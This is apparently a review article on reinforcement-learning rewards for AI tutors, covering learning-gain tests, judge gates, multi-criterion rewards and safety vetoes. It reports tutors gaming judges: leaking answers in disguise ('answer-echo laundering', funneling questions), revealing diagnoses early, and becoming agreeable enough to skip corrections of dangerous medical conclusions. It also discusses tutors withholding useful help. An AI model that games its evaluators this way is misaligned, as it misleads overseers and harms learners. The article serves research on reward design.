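The same quick method solves both problems without finding the root. In the first problem, *m*² − 2*m* equals 7, so adding 1 gives 8. In the new problem, *r*² − 5*r* equals 4, so adding 10 gives 14. Remembering "8" doesn't help with the new problem, and noticing that *m*² − 2*m* + 1 is the square of *m* − 1 isn't enough, because *r*² − 5*r* + 10 isn't a perfect square. Without tutoring, Llama solved each problem in 6 of 16 attempts.

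Macina and colleagues made the new problems in four steps. They started from 10,000 training problems and 500 test problems in BigMath, the collection that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used.

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem with different numbers, a different story or both, keeping the structure of the solution and the form of the answer.
2. The same model solved the new problem in a fresh context, without seeing the intended answer. The researchers accepted the problem only if the two answers matched, and allowed up to three more tries if they didn't.
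3. Llama attempted the original and the new problem 16 times each. The researchers stored its solve rates and never showed them to the tutor.
4. They rejected any new problem that Llama solved more than 75% of the time, or whose solve rate differed from the original's by more than 0.375, and had Gemini write another.

This gave 98.8% of the problems an accepted partner. For the rest, the student takes its post-test on the original problem. The published dataset excludes pairs in which either solve rate was zero or above 0.9. It contains 8,671 pairs, with 8,238 for training and 433 for testing.

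The new problems are about as hard as the originals on average, with solve rates of 0.280 and 0.289 in the training set. Individual pairs match less closely. The correlation between the two solve rates is about 0.65, and the rules allow a pair in which Llama solves the original 6 times out of 16 and the new problem 12 times. The reward compares the student's results on the new problem with its earlier results on that same problem, so these differences don't give the tutor an unfair advantage.

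The answer check is less reassuring, because a model that solves a problem it wrote may repeat its own mistake, and matching answers don't prove that both problems need the same method. Still, Adak and colleagues found very little evidence on transfer in research on AI tutors, so even a close variant is a stricter test than most.

### What the student keeps

When the conversation ends, a program replaces every tutor message with the placeholder "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages unchanged. The turns still alternate, so the student model receives a normally structured chat, and it then attempts the new problem 16 times.

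Ana's conversation would shrink to her first answer, 4/3, a hidden message and 1/2, none of which helps with 7/8 − 1/4. Ben's would still contain his observation that 4/3 is more than 5/6 and his conversion to twelfths, which he could imitate. Masking also removes much of the value of questions that leave the student only a small calculation. For example, Scarlatos and colleagues' tutor asked for $50 divided by 2. With that question hidden, the student's reply is just 25, with nothing to show what the number was for.

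Macina and colleagues justify masking by citing research suggesting that students retain far more of what they produce themselves than of what they passively read. Masking turns this tendency into an absolute rule by removing everything the tutor wrote and keeping everything the student wrote, including mistakes. A child can learn from a clear explanation or a worked example without repeating it, but under this test the tutor gets no credit for an explanation unless it shows up in what the student writes.

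Masking hides the tutor's words, but if the tutor states a solution and the student writes it out again, the student's copy stays visible. During development, the researchers saw tutors give the answer and ask the student to repeat it.

### From test results to a reward

The learning gain depends on the student's solve rate on the new problem before and after the conversation:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before), if the student improved

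gain = after − before, if it didn't

Say the student solves the new problem 4 times out of 16 before the conversation and 7 times out of 16 after it. Its solve rate rises by 0.1875, from 0.25 to 0.4375. Dividing that rise by the room for improvement, 0.75, gives a gain of 0.25. If the student solved it only 2 times afterwards, the gain would be −0.125.

Dividing gains by the room for improvement is familiar in physics education. Hake's *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* compared test results from 62 introductory mechanics courses with a total of 6,542 students. Classes with higher starting scores tended to have smaller plain gains, with a correlation of −0.49. Dividing the gains by the room for improvement brought the correlation to 0.02, so classes that started at different levels could be compared more fairly.

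Hake averaged over whole classes, but a single conversation gives a much noisier result. If Llama already solves a problem 12 times out of 16, one more correct solution produces a gain of 0.25. If it starts at 4 out of 16, the same gain takes three more correct solutions. Luck therefore affects the reward more when the problem is easy for the student.

The judge's verdicts then determine what happens to the gain:

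reward = gain × length discount, if the conversation passes both gates and the gain is positive

reward = gain, if it passes both gates and the gain is zero or negative

reward = −0.2, if it fails either gate

In the example, the tutor gets a reward of 0.25 if it passes both gates and keeps its messages short. If it fails either gate, it gets −0.2, even if the student then solves the new problem 16 times out of 16.

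TutorRL's hard version also gave every rejected conversation a fixed score of −1.0, and its student gained little. Macina and colleagues argue that a fixed score works better with their test because telling the student the answer no longer raises the gain, so the penalty doesn't have to outweigh an incentive to tell. They therefore used −0.2 for all four model sizes instead of tuning the score for each one.

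The size of the penalty can still matter. If a conversation passes both gates but leaves the student with four fewer correct solutions out of 16, its reward is −0.25, which is lower than the score for giving the student the answer. Training can therefore still favor giving the answer when honest teaching badly confuses the student.

### The two gates

A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the problem, the correct answer, and the messages the student saw. It gives three verdicts on each gate, and the majority decides.

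The handover gate rejects a conversation if the tutor gives the solution outright or leaves the student only trivial work. The correctness gate rejects it if the tutor says something mathematically false, calls a correct step wrong, confirms a wrong one, or never addresses a student's mistake. It also rejects garbled messages and conversations in which the tutor doesn't try to teach. The TutorRL conversation about the square-root key, in which the tutor praised a wrong answer, should fail this gate.

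Majority voting reduces how often the judge's occasional errors cause a good conversation to be rejected. With a 5% error rate, TutorRL's rule that all four verdicts must be favorable would reject about 19% of good conversations, while Eduardo's two majority votes would reject about 1.4%. But majority voting also misses more leaks. If each reading had a 70% chance of catching a particular leak, TutorRL's two leakage readings would catch it 91% of the time and Eduardo's majority vote 78% of the time.

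### The discount for length

Long messages and long private reasoning reduce a positive reward. Macina and colleagues measure length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. Each message has a budget of 150 tokens, and the reasoning before it, which the student never sees, has a budget of 512. Anything within the budget counts in full. Beyond it, the multiplier is

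1 / (1 + ((length − budget) / budget)²)

A message of 225 tokens thus gets a multiplier of 0.8, one of 300 tokens gets 0.5 and one of 450 gets 0.2. The multiplier for a whole conversation is an average in which longer messages count for more. With one message of 300 tokens and two of 50, it is

(300 × 0.5 + 100 × 1) / 400 = 0.625

and a gain of 0.25 becomes a reward of about 0.16. In a simple average over the three messages, the multiplier would be 0.83, and the tutor could push it close to 1 by adding short, empty remarks.

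Reasoning has its own multiplier, calculated in the same way, and the two are multiplied together, so a tutor can't make up for a lecture by reasoning less. The discount is mainly meant to keep the tutor cheap to run. It also discourages tutors from writing out long solutions, but not from simply stating the answer.

### Removing one condition at a time

To find out what each condition contributes, Macina and colleagues trained the 4B tutor four times, once with the full method and three times with one condition removed. They ran each tutor on 494 held-out problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged leakage and rated the teaching in whole conversations from 1 to 5. The MathTutorBench scoring model rated single messages that the tutors wrote for conversations from *MathDial*.

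| Training method | Gain on the new problem | Conversations with a leak | Conversation rating (1–5) | Message score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 | 7.92 |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 | 6.10 |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 3.18 | 6.48 |
| Without the new problem | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 | 5.25 |

The gains are practically identical, differing by far less than the margin of error on each, which is about 0.04 either way. Training is supposed to raise the gain, but a reader could not tell from the gain alone that one tutor gave away the solution twice as often as another.

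The teaching ratings, which were not part of the reward, do differ between the tutors. Removing the gates lowered the message score by 1.82 points, removing masking by 1.44, and removing the new problem by 2.67. The message scores also fell in all three cases on Eedi conversations with real students, although by less. On those conversations, the scoring model rated the AI tutor's message above the human tutor's 74.0% of the time without the gates and 72.4% with the full method, so this measure gives weaker support for the gates.

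The 13% leakage without masking isn't comparable with the other figures. In 27% of that tutor's turns, its reasoning used up the token limit and the student received an empty message, which can't leak anything. The limit on total length also cut short 40% of its conversations. The experiment therefore gives no reliable estimate of how masking affects leakage.

Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, at one size, and tested one saved copy of it. Their margins of error cover the choice of test problems but not differences between training runs, which can be large. Such differences probably explain why TutorRL's leakage once rose by about 8 points under a higher penalty. Leakage rose by much more, 30 points, without the gates, so the gates very likely reduce it. The 16-point rise without the new problem is weaker evidence that the new problem also reduces leakage.

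That increase has a plausible explanation, though. The tutor trained without the new problem still had the gates and the mask, but its student took the test on the problem they had just discussed. If the student had repeated the answer in its own message, it could still copy the answer from there. Telling the student the answer could then raise the gain again, and the gates had to counteract that incentive.

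### Why training doesn't remove a useless habit

Training changes a tutor only by comparing its conversations with one another, so the tutor may keep giving away solutions even after doing so no longer helps. Eduardo uses Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), a relative of GRPO from Qi, Zhou and colleagues' *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the usual form they give, the advantage is a conversation's reward minus its group's average, without dividing by the spread.

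DPPO and GRPO limit each update differently. GRPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probability. It therefore blocks raising a rare token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, a hundredfold change that moves very little probability, but may allow lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.8, which moves 0.19. DPPO limits the amount of probability that moves, and Macina and colleagues chose it because it keeps training stable over long conversations.

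Imagine a group of four conversations about the same problem. In two, the tutor asks questions and the student works out the solution. In the other two, the tutor hands it over. After all four, the student solves the new problem 7 times out of 16, up from 4, and every message is short:

| What the tutor did | Reward without gates | Advantage without gates | Reward with gates | Advantage with gates |
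| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked questions (two conversations) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.225 |
| Handed over the solution (two conversations) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.225 |

Without the gates, the average reward is 0.25 and every advantage is zero, so the update changes nothing. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes this as a general property of group comparisons, in which identical rewards give no learning signal. With the gates, the average falls to 0.025, and the update from the same four conversations makes the tutor more likely to ask questions and less likely to tell.

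Actual rewards are never this uniform, because the student's attempts vary by chance. Even if a conversation taught the student nothing and its true solve rate stayed at 0.25, it would get 7 or more of 16 attempts right about 8% of the time. This luck favors telling in some groups and asking questions in others, and it tends to cancel out over many groups, so it doesn't consistently push the tutor to drop the habit.

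Macina and colleagues' main finding is that the student's gain levels off at about 0.24 whether the student constructs the solution or copies it, so the reward alone doesn't distinguish teaching from giving the answer. Their results for a larger model, Qwen3-14B, support this. Before training, the model gave away the solution in 98% of conversations, and its student gained 0.19. After training with the full method, it did so in 32%, and the gain was 0.21.

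Students like Ana and Ben would have produced a different result, because only Ben could solve a new problem afterwards. Telling them the solution would earn the tutor less reward than asking questions, so training would discourage telling even without a gate. The tutor needs the gate partly because Llama doesn't seem to do any worse when it is told the solution. That may be partly because Llama benefits from seeing its own earlier attempts. Tutors that gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, and the researchers infer that much of the gain comes from those attempts.

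The origin of the 4B tutor's tendency to leak is less clear. Before training, 70% of its turns reached the student empty, so its measured leakage of 17% is a poor guide to how much it would have leaked otherwise. Training may have left an existing tendency unchanged or strengthened it, resulting in the 61% leakage without gates. The gain rose from 0.10 before training to 0.25 with the full method, but some of that improvement probably comes from the student receiving messages at all, since training cut the share of empty ones to 4%.

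Like the test, the gates help only when conversations in the same group get different results. If every conversation fails, every reward is −0.2 and every advantage is again zero. Eduardo reduces this risk by holding 16 conversations per problem, twice as many as TutorRL. But if a tutor leaks 98% of the time on every problem, and if the leaks are independent and the judge catches them all, all 16 conversations would still fail in about 72% of groups. Training would then have to rely on the rest.

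Even with all three conditions, the 4B tutor leaked in 31% of conversations, the 9B tutor in 25% and the 14B tutor in 32%. The 27B tutor leaked in only 9%, the same rate as before training. Using one setting for every size saved the researchers from tuning a penalty, but leakage still differed between sizes. Some of the remaining leaks may have occurred because the researchers used Qwen to decide which conversations failed during training, but Gemini to count leaks afterwards. If Qwen passes a conversation that Gemini would count as a leak, the tutor keeps its full reward.

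## Rewards that combine several teaching criteria

A tutor can pass both of Eduardo's gates and raise the student's solve rate, yet teach in a way that would discourage a child. It might be curt, cram several ideas into each message or repeat a hint that has already failed. A test after the conversation catches these faults poorly, because a simulated student doesn't get tired or discouraged. Some developers therefore have a judge model score such qualities directly and train the tutor on the scores.

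Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and the company iFLYTEK use eight criteria in *PEARL*:

- **Accuracy:** the tutor's maths and feedback are right.
- **Leakage control:** the tutor doesn't give away the answer or the key steps too early.
- **Completeness:** the tutor covers the necessary steps and brings the lesson to a proper end.
- **Cognitive load:** messages are short, clear and relevant.
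- **Guidance:** the tutor's questions leave most of the problem-solving to the student.
- **Metacognition:** the tutor gets the student to explain and check their own thinking.
- **Adaptivity:** the tutor changes its approach when the student is stuck.
- **Emotional support:** the tutor is encouraging and treats mistakes as a chance to learn.

The leakage criterion is fairly lenient because it lets the tutor explain a step directly once the student has made enough attempts, stays stuck or asks for an explanation.

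### When one criterion outweighs another

The obvious way to combine the scores is to average them. But GRPO compares conversations within a group, so a criterion on which they differ widely has more influence than one on which they differ little. Suppose a tutor holds four conversations about a problem, and the judge scores only emotional support and guidance:

| Conversation | Support | Guidance | Advantage if scores are averaged first | Average of separate advantages |
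| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm, better guidance | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1.21 | +1 |
| Warm, weaker guidance | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.73 | 0 |
| Cool, better guidance | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Cool, weaker guidance | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.21 | −1 |

Averaging the scores before calculating the advantage makes the tutor warmer, even at the expense of guidance. The support scores are 0.8 apart and the guidance scores only 0.2 apart, so support has four times the influence, even though nobody decided it matters more. Calculating an advantage for each criterion and then averaging the advantages gives both criteria the same influence, so the two middle conversations get the same result.

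In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out another problem with adding scores first. When GRPO compares two conversations on two pass-or-fail criteria and one meets neither, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one or both, because dividing by the spread removes the difference. Computing a separate advantage for each criterion makes meeting both count twice as much as meeting one. The researchers tested this on a small model that had to call software tools correctly and in a set format. Over five training runs, separate advantages raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

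Separate advantages have the drawback of magnifying tiny differences. If seven of eight conversations score 0.90 for accuracy and the eighth scores 0.91, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get if the others had scored 0. The extra 0.01 may be just noise from the judge.

### From eight scores to one reward

The tutor in *PEARL* starts out as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. It first learns to imitate DeepSeek-V3.2, a larger model, from 193,000 examples of tutoring simulated students. Reinforcement learning then takes six steps:

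1. The tutor holds eight conversations about the same problem, with a student that starts each one with the same knowledge and habits.
2. A judge model scores each conversation on all eight criteria. It also sees what the simulated student is supposed to know, so it can check whether the help was suitable. The researchers trained this judge on 803,000 examples that Gemini 3 Pro had scored.
3. If the tutoring is incomplete, every score becomes zero. Without this completion gate, a tutor could earn points for kindness and for not leaking the answer by stopping early.
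4. A program rounds the result for each criterion to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so 0.90 and 0.91 become equal.
5. The program deducts a little for extra turns. A rounded score of 0.7 stands for the range from 0.6 to 0.8, and only the part above 0.6 shrinks, by 2% for each turn beyond the shortest completed conversation. Ten extra turns reduce 0.7 to 0.68, which is still above anything in the range below.
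6. The program calculates a separate advantage for each criterion and averages the eight.

Step 6 can magnify the small turn penalty. If all eight conversations score 0.7 on a criterion before the penalty and one of them runs a single turn longer, its score drops to 0.698 and its advantage on that criterion is −2.65. Rounding makes such ties more common, so length can decide the comparison when the judge's scores show no clear difference in quality.

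### What judges and teachers thought of the result

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the tutor out of 100 before and after training. The overall score rose from 69.1 to 84.2. Leakage control rose from 41.1 to 76.5 and metacognition from 37.0 to 82.6, and these two criteria account for two-thirds of the overall improvement. Guidance rose only from 73.1 to 77.3. GPT-5.1 scored 85.7 overall and Gemini 3 Flash 90.4.

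This judge is not fully independent, because the training judge had learned from the scores of a closely related Gemini model. The researchers therefore also asked experienced teachers to compare whole conversations without knowing which tutor was which. The teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original model in 64% of comparisons, preferred the original in 31%, and rated the rest as ties. They preferred GPT-5.1 to the trained tutor by 52% to 38%, and Gemini 3 Flash by 56% to 38%.

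The researchers also added the parts of the method one by one. The scores below come from their own training judge, so they are not comparable with Gemini's:

| Version | Leakage control | Overall | Average rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 75.9 | 81.5 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 74.1 | 88.6 | 16.7 |
| Separate advantages added | 84.7 | 91.0 | 16.4 |
| Rounding added | 84.7 | 92.1 | 15.0 |
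| Turn penalty added | 89.3 | 92.9 | 6.9 |

Reinforcement learning without separate advantages raised the overall score by 7 points but reduced leakage control. Adding separate advantages then raised leakage control by more than 10 points, which is consistent with other criteria having outweighed it before. The turn penalty shortened conversations by more than half but lowered the guidance score from 93.3 to 88.6.

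All of this depends on the judge, which agreed with teachers on 82% of 300 pairs of conversations, but on only 69% of the pairs that were close in quality. Many comparisons in training are probably close, because they compare attempts by the same tutor with the same student. The scoring model from MathTutorBench, which other researchers used to rate single messages from TutorRL and Eduardo, agreed with the teachers on just 51% of pairs. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to the quality of whole conversations.

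### Revealed diagnoses and dangerous politeness

Some mistakes are too serious to be offset by a good score on other criteria. *ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a tutor to lead groups of simulated medical students through a patient's case. In each turn, the tutor writes private notes on every student and on the group, then asks a question meant for all of them.

In early experiments with more general rewards, the tutor found two shortcuts. When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor revealed the diagnosis early, so the students no longer had to examine the evidence. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or skipped a correction after a student drew a dangerous conclusion about the patient.

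In the final version, a judge scores each reply on seven criteria, covering its format, the analysis of the students, and medical accuracy and safety. One criterion is whether the reply poses an open question instead of giving a statement or answer, so revealing the diagnosis lowers the score. The researchers added a veto for dangerous errors. If a reply gets a negative score for medical accuracy, patient safety or required format, its reward is −15, whatever its other scores. Otherwise the reward is the sum of the scores.

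The veto applied to 8–12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later. He and colleagues conclude that the tutor learned the limits. However, the drop doesn't show how much safer the tutor became, because most early vetoes were for unsafe advice or faulty formatting, and formatting is much easier to fix. The same judge also decided what counted as unsafe throughout training.

Comparing the tutor with and without the veto gives better evidence. On new cases, a GPT-4.1 judge gave the full version 8.26 out of 10 for medical professionalism and safety, and the version without the veto 6.92. The two versions scored almost the same for teaching strategy (8.33 and 8.30) and for managing the group (8.41 and 8.39). According to this judge, the veto made the tutor safer without making it teach noticeably worse.

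A large penalty can still distort training. Suppose seven acceptable replies score between 9 and 11, with an average of 10. GRPO would normally discourage those that score 9. If an eighth reply scores −15, the group average falls to about 6.9, and even the weakest acceptable replies get a positive advantage. The tutor learns to avoid the dangerous reply but learns little about which of the others is best. This matters less as vetoes become rare.

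### Sums, vetoes and gates

Suppose a medical student wants to give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. One tutor replies warmly, asks a good question about the dose and doesn't mention the allergy. Another is curt and asks a clumsy question, but makes sure the student notices the allergy. Here are their rewards under three rules:

| Reply | Guidance | Support | Safety | Sum | Veto on safety | Support counts only if safe |
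| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm but dangerous | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | −15 | 0.9 |
| Curt but safe | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The sum favors the dangerous reply. Doubling the weight on safety would reverse the order here, but the designer would have to find a weight that works in every case. However, a sum gives credit for partial improvement even when every reply in a group has a serious fault, and a small error by the judge changes it only slightly. Sums therefore suit qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity or warmth.

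A veto prevents high scores on other criteria from making up for a critical failure. *CARE* (2026), a method for training language models in general, uses a milder form that multiplies the reward by zero if a reply breaks any hard rule. An unsafe reply then scores no higher than a useless one, whereas a penalty of −15 puts it far below.

The last column shows a gate on one part of the reward. The dangerous reply still earns credit for guidance but none for friendliness. Eduardo and *PEARL* apply their gates to the whole reward, so they work much like vetoes. A partial gate is useful when one goal is easier than another. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems concisely, and it quickly learned to sacrifice correctness for brevity. Halving the weight on brevity hardly changed how often answers ran too long. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct raised accuracy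 on AIME, a hard maths contest, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Vetoes and gates both need a judge that can reliably tell a pass from a failure. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, tested the judges that Khan Academy uses to monitor its tutor. The judge for given-away answers missed 29% of cases, and the judge for maths errors missed 41%. A gate that relied on the maths judge would give full reward to about two in five conversations containing maths errors. The tutor also learns nothing from pass-or-fail rules when every attempt fails, as with Eduardo's gates. These rules therefore suit serious failures that are fairly uncommon and easy to recognise.

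### Judged teaching and actual learning

The reward in *PEARL* comes entirely from the judge. The student never takes a test afterwards, so a tutor can score well even if its students learn nothing. The same is true of the final ClinTutor-R1. Macina and colleagues, by contrast, use the judge only for Eduardo's two gates, so a tutor that already passes both can't raise its reward further through the judge.

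Studies judge teaching much more often than they test learners. Adak and colleagues surveyed 88 studies and found that 76 had evidence of at least teaching quality, but only 10 directly measured what people learned. Judged teaching quality and learning can diverge, as they did when Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded a tutor only for satisfying a judge of its teaching.

A list of criteria can also leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained on a list of criteria for medical answers. Judge models that used such a list preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same class of judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they had no list. In *PEARL*, the teachers preferred the trained tutor, which is good evidence against a failure of that size, although they were also judging conversations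 with simulated students.

Ratings from learners cannot replace a test either. Two hundred medical students rated ClinTutor-R1 and OpenAI's o3 on the quality of the instruction, how natural the exchange felt and whether they would recommend the tutor. ClinTutor-R1 averaged 8.61 out of 10 and o3 averaged 8.42. A friendly tutor that avoids awkward corrections could score well on all three criteria.

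Khan Academy's live experiments compare the tutor's judged behaviour with what students do next. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 in one part of the tutor made it give away final answers 97% less often, and shortening the guidance it received from a maths-checking component made it do so 86% less often. Udeshi and colleagues report no significant change in how often students got the next question right unaided in either case. The second change also lowered students' cognitive engagement by 18%, apparently because more of them kept asking for the answer. Telling the tutor how well the student knew an exercise's prerequisite skills, and having it review weak ones with a worked example, did raise success on the next question by 2.7% (±2.5%). With margins of error like this, the experiments on giving away answers could have missed a small benefit, but their results are still a reason not to assume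 that students learn more when the tutor gives away fewer answers.

*The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a tutor in a Berkeley programming course, using 10,235 pieces of student code. A judge model rated 89% of the first version's messages as good guidance, against 90% for the second. But students acted on a larger share of the second version's feedback, by 9 to 21 percentage points depending on the assignment. The versions ran a year apart, so differences between the classes may explain part of the gap.

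## How tutors reveal answers despite a penalty

A penalty or a gate can only discourage leaks that the judge model detects, and a tutor can do the student's work in ways that look like teaching. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noticed that tutors trained with a low penalty often stated solutions outright or asked the student for a final step such as "2+3=?".

Leaks range from plain to well disguised. These are five that a tutor could use, most of them on Ana's problem, 5/6 − 1/3:

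- **Stating the answer:** "It's 1/2."
- **Asking for the last fragment:** "So, 2+3=?", when the answer to the problem is 5.
- **Naming the key step inside a question:** "What do you get if you turn 1/3 into sixths?"
- **Laying out the path so that only arithmetic remains:** "Write both fractions in sixths, subtract the top numbers and simplify."
- **Answer-echo laundering:** "1/3 is 2/6, so the answer is 1/2. Now write that out yourself."

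Macina and colleagues named the last of these. It gets around the masking, which hides the tutor's words but not the student's copy of them. A copied "1/2" is useless for 7/8 − 1/4, but if the student has also copied the conversion to sixths, the student can use that line as a worked example.

An echo can also occur in a conversation that looks like good guidance. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' example about the square-root key, the tutor stated the wrong answer, 81. It then added "we're not giving the answer away" and asked what the answer should have been, leaving the student nothing to do but agree.

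### When leaking pays

Let *s* be the student's solve rate after a conversation and *d* the chance that the judge rejects the conversation, with L for leaking and T for teaching. Under TutorRL's main reward, each rejection costs λ, so the average reward is *s* − λ*d*. Leaking earns more than teaching when

*s*_L − λ*d*_L > *s*_T − λ*d*_T

If the judge rejects leaks more often than teaching, this is the same as

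λ < (*s*_L − *s*_T) / (*d*_L − *d*_T)

Suppose the student solves the problem 90% of the time after a leak and 50% of the time after real teaching, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of real teaching. If the judge catches a plain leak 95% of the time, leaking stops paying at λ = 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If it catches a disguised leak only 40% of the time, leaking pays until λ reaches 0.4/0.35, or 1.14. The average rewards at three penalties are:

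| What the tutor does | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks plainly | 0.66 | 0.19 | −0.29 |
| Leaks in disguise | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Teaches | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

At λ = 0.75, a tutor gets a higher reward for teaching than for leaking answers openly, but the highest reward for disguising its leaks. It can learn to do this without planning to. If a few of its eight conversations about a problem happen to contain a disguised leak, they will tend to get the highest rewards, and training will make such conversations more common. The share of conversations that the judge rejects could then fall from 95% to 40%, even though the tutor leaks the answer in every conversation.

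The penalty has to be larger when leaks are better disguised. If the judge catches a leak 10% of the time, leaking earns more reward than teaching as long as λ is below 8. At 5%, the judge rejects leaks no more often than it rejects teaching, so no penalty is large enough. Extra readings by the same judge help if it misses leaks by chance, but not if its criteria allow them.

Eduardo's reward changes this calculation, because leaking doesn't raise the gain on its test. Suppose the gain is 0.25 either way and a rejected conversation gets −0.2. With the same chances of rejection, teaching averages 0.23, a disguised leak 0.07 and a plain leak −0.18. Leaking now earns less than teaching whenever the judge rejects it more often, whatever the size of the penalty. But if the judge almost never notices a leak, the penalty barely lowers the tutor's average reward, so training does little to remove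 that kind of leak.

### What Eduardo's judge rejects

Macina and colleagues wrote the rules for their handover gate to cover disguised leaks as well as plain ones. The judge rejects a conversation if the tutor does any of the following:

1. It states the final answer, in any form, before the student has written it. Putting the answer inside a question counts.
2. It names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has attempted anything.
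3. It lays out the complete solution and leaves the student only arithmetic or restating.

A tutor can reveal the key step by asking a question, so the judge has to treat any question that names, assumes or carries out that step as a statement. The researchers give the example "what do you get when you factor out x?", which tells the student to factor. They based this rule on the distinction between funneling and focusing. The correctness gate rejects a tutor for getting the student to echo content that the tutor supplied.

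The tutor may still ask guiding questions, narrow the possibilities, go over steps the student has produced, and demonstrate the method on a different example. It may also name the method once the student has made an attempt. To reject a conversation for handover, the judge must quote the message that broke the rule.

The rule about attempts has a loophole because a guess counts as an attempt under the tutor's instructions, though a question like "how do I do this?" does not. Ana's answer of 4/3 would therefore count, and the tutor could immediately tell her to find a common denominator. A tutor could learn to get a quick guess from every student and then name the method.

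A tutor can also split the solution into several small questions, so that no single message reveals all of it. Macina and colleagues published a conversation in which their 27B tutor helped a simulated student find the third term of a sequence that starts 2, 6 and triples each time. The tutor asked what the second term was, what rule the problem gave for getting from one term to the next, and what to do to 6 to find the third term. The trained tutor left more to the student than the untrained model, which had stated that tripling 2 gives 6. But the problem contained the answers to the first two questions, and those answers left the student little to decide in the third.

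### One model, two leakage rates

The untrained Qwen2.5-7B model, from which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues made their tutors, appears in both the 2025 TutorRL paper and the 2026 Eduardo paper. Its leakage rate is three times as high in the later one:

| | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 93% |
| After TutorRL training | 5% to 90%, depending on the penalty | 83% (released model) |

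The model didn't change, and the test problems are nearly the same, so most of the 64-point gap must come from how the researchers ran and judged the conversations. In 2025, Gemma used the same written criteria as the training judge, which prohibit giving the full answer "upfront or within the first message". Suppose a tutor asks Ana how she got 4/3, then gives her the answer in its third message. A judge could accept that under the 2025 criteria, but Eduardo's first rule clearly forbids it.

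Macina and colleagues published the rules for their training gates but no separate wording for the final leakage count, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from stricter rules and how much from a stricter judge. They also gave the tutor and the student different instructions and let conversations run longer, which gives a tutor more chances to reveal the answer.

The 83% for the released TutorRL model is even harder to interpret because the model card doesn't give the penalty used in training. The card, for *TutorRL-7B* on the researchers' eth-nlped account, identifies it as the version that doesn't write private notes. The released model could be one that leaked answers in about 5% of conversations by the 2025 count, or in far more.

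Comparisons within one paper are safer. In the 2026 paper, the released model leaked answers 10 percentage points less often than the untrained one, a larger difference than the margins of error can explain. In the 2025 paper, training with λ = 0.75 cut leakage by 19 points, or nearly two-thirds, from a much lower starting rate. Perhaps training mostly removed the leaks that the 2025 criteria describe and left those they permit, as the calculation above would predict. This is only a plausible reading, because the released model may have been trained with a low penalty or may have handled unfamiliar instructions badly.

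Judges can disagree even when they score the same tutors on the same aspects of teaching. *PEARL* scores leakage control out of 100, with higher scores for tutors that leak less. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave GPT-5.1 a score of 51.6, while the researchers' own judge gave it 84.9. Gemini also scored DeepSeek-V3.2 10 points above GPT-5.1, and the other judge scored it 8 points below. The criteria also include partial leaks, such as offering candidate answers that the student only has to check. A study that classifies conversations as leaks or non-leaks has to count these as one or the other.

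Measured leakage also depends on whether conversations or individual tutor moves are counted. Training didn't change the share of conversations in which Eduardo's 27B tutor leaked. But when Macina and colleagues classified each move the tutor made with a different simulated student, they found that the share supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2% with training. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) found that tutors generally leak more when students press them for the answer.

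### Withholding too much

A tutor can avoid every leak by giving no useful help. Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash came close to doing this on TutorRL's test, as did the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded only for satisfying the judge. The earlier LearnLM 1.5 Pro leaked in 2.6% of conversations and raised the student's solve rate by only 1.5 points.

A judge that mistakes hints for leaks pushes tutors in this direction. Suppose a tutor can ask vague questions, give a real hint or leak in disguise:

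| What the tutor does | Solve rate | Chance of rejection | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks vague questions | 0.30 | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gives a hint | 0.50 | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Leaks in disguise | 0.90 | 40% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The disguised leak earns the most reward when λ is below 1.5, and vague questions earn the most when it is above 1.5. The hint doesn't earn the most at any λ. If the judge rejected only 5% of hints, the hint would earn the most at any λ between 1.14 and 4. So when tutors either leak answers or withhold help, a more accurate judge may be the only remedy.

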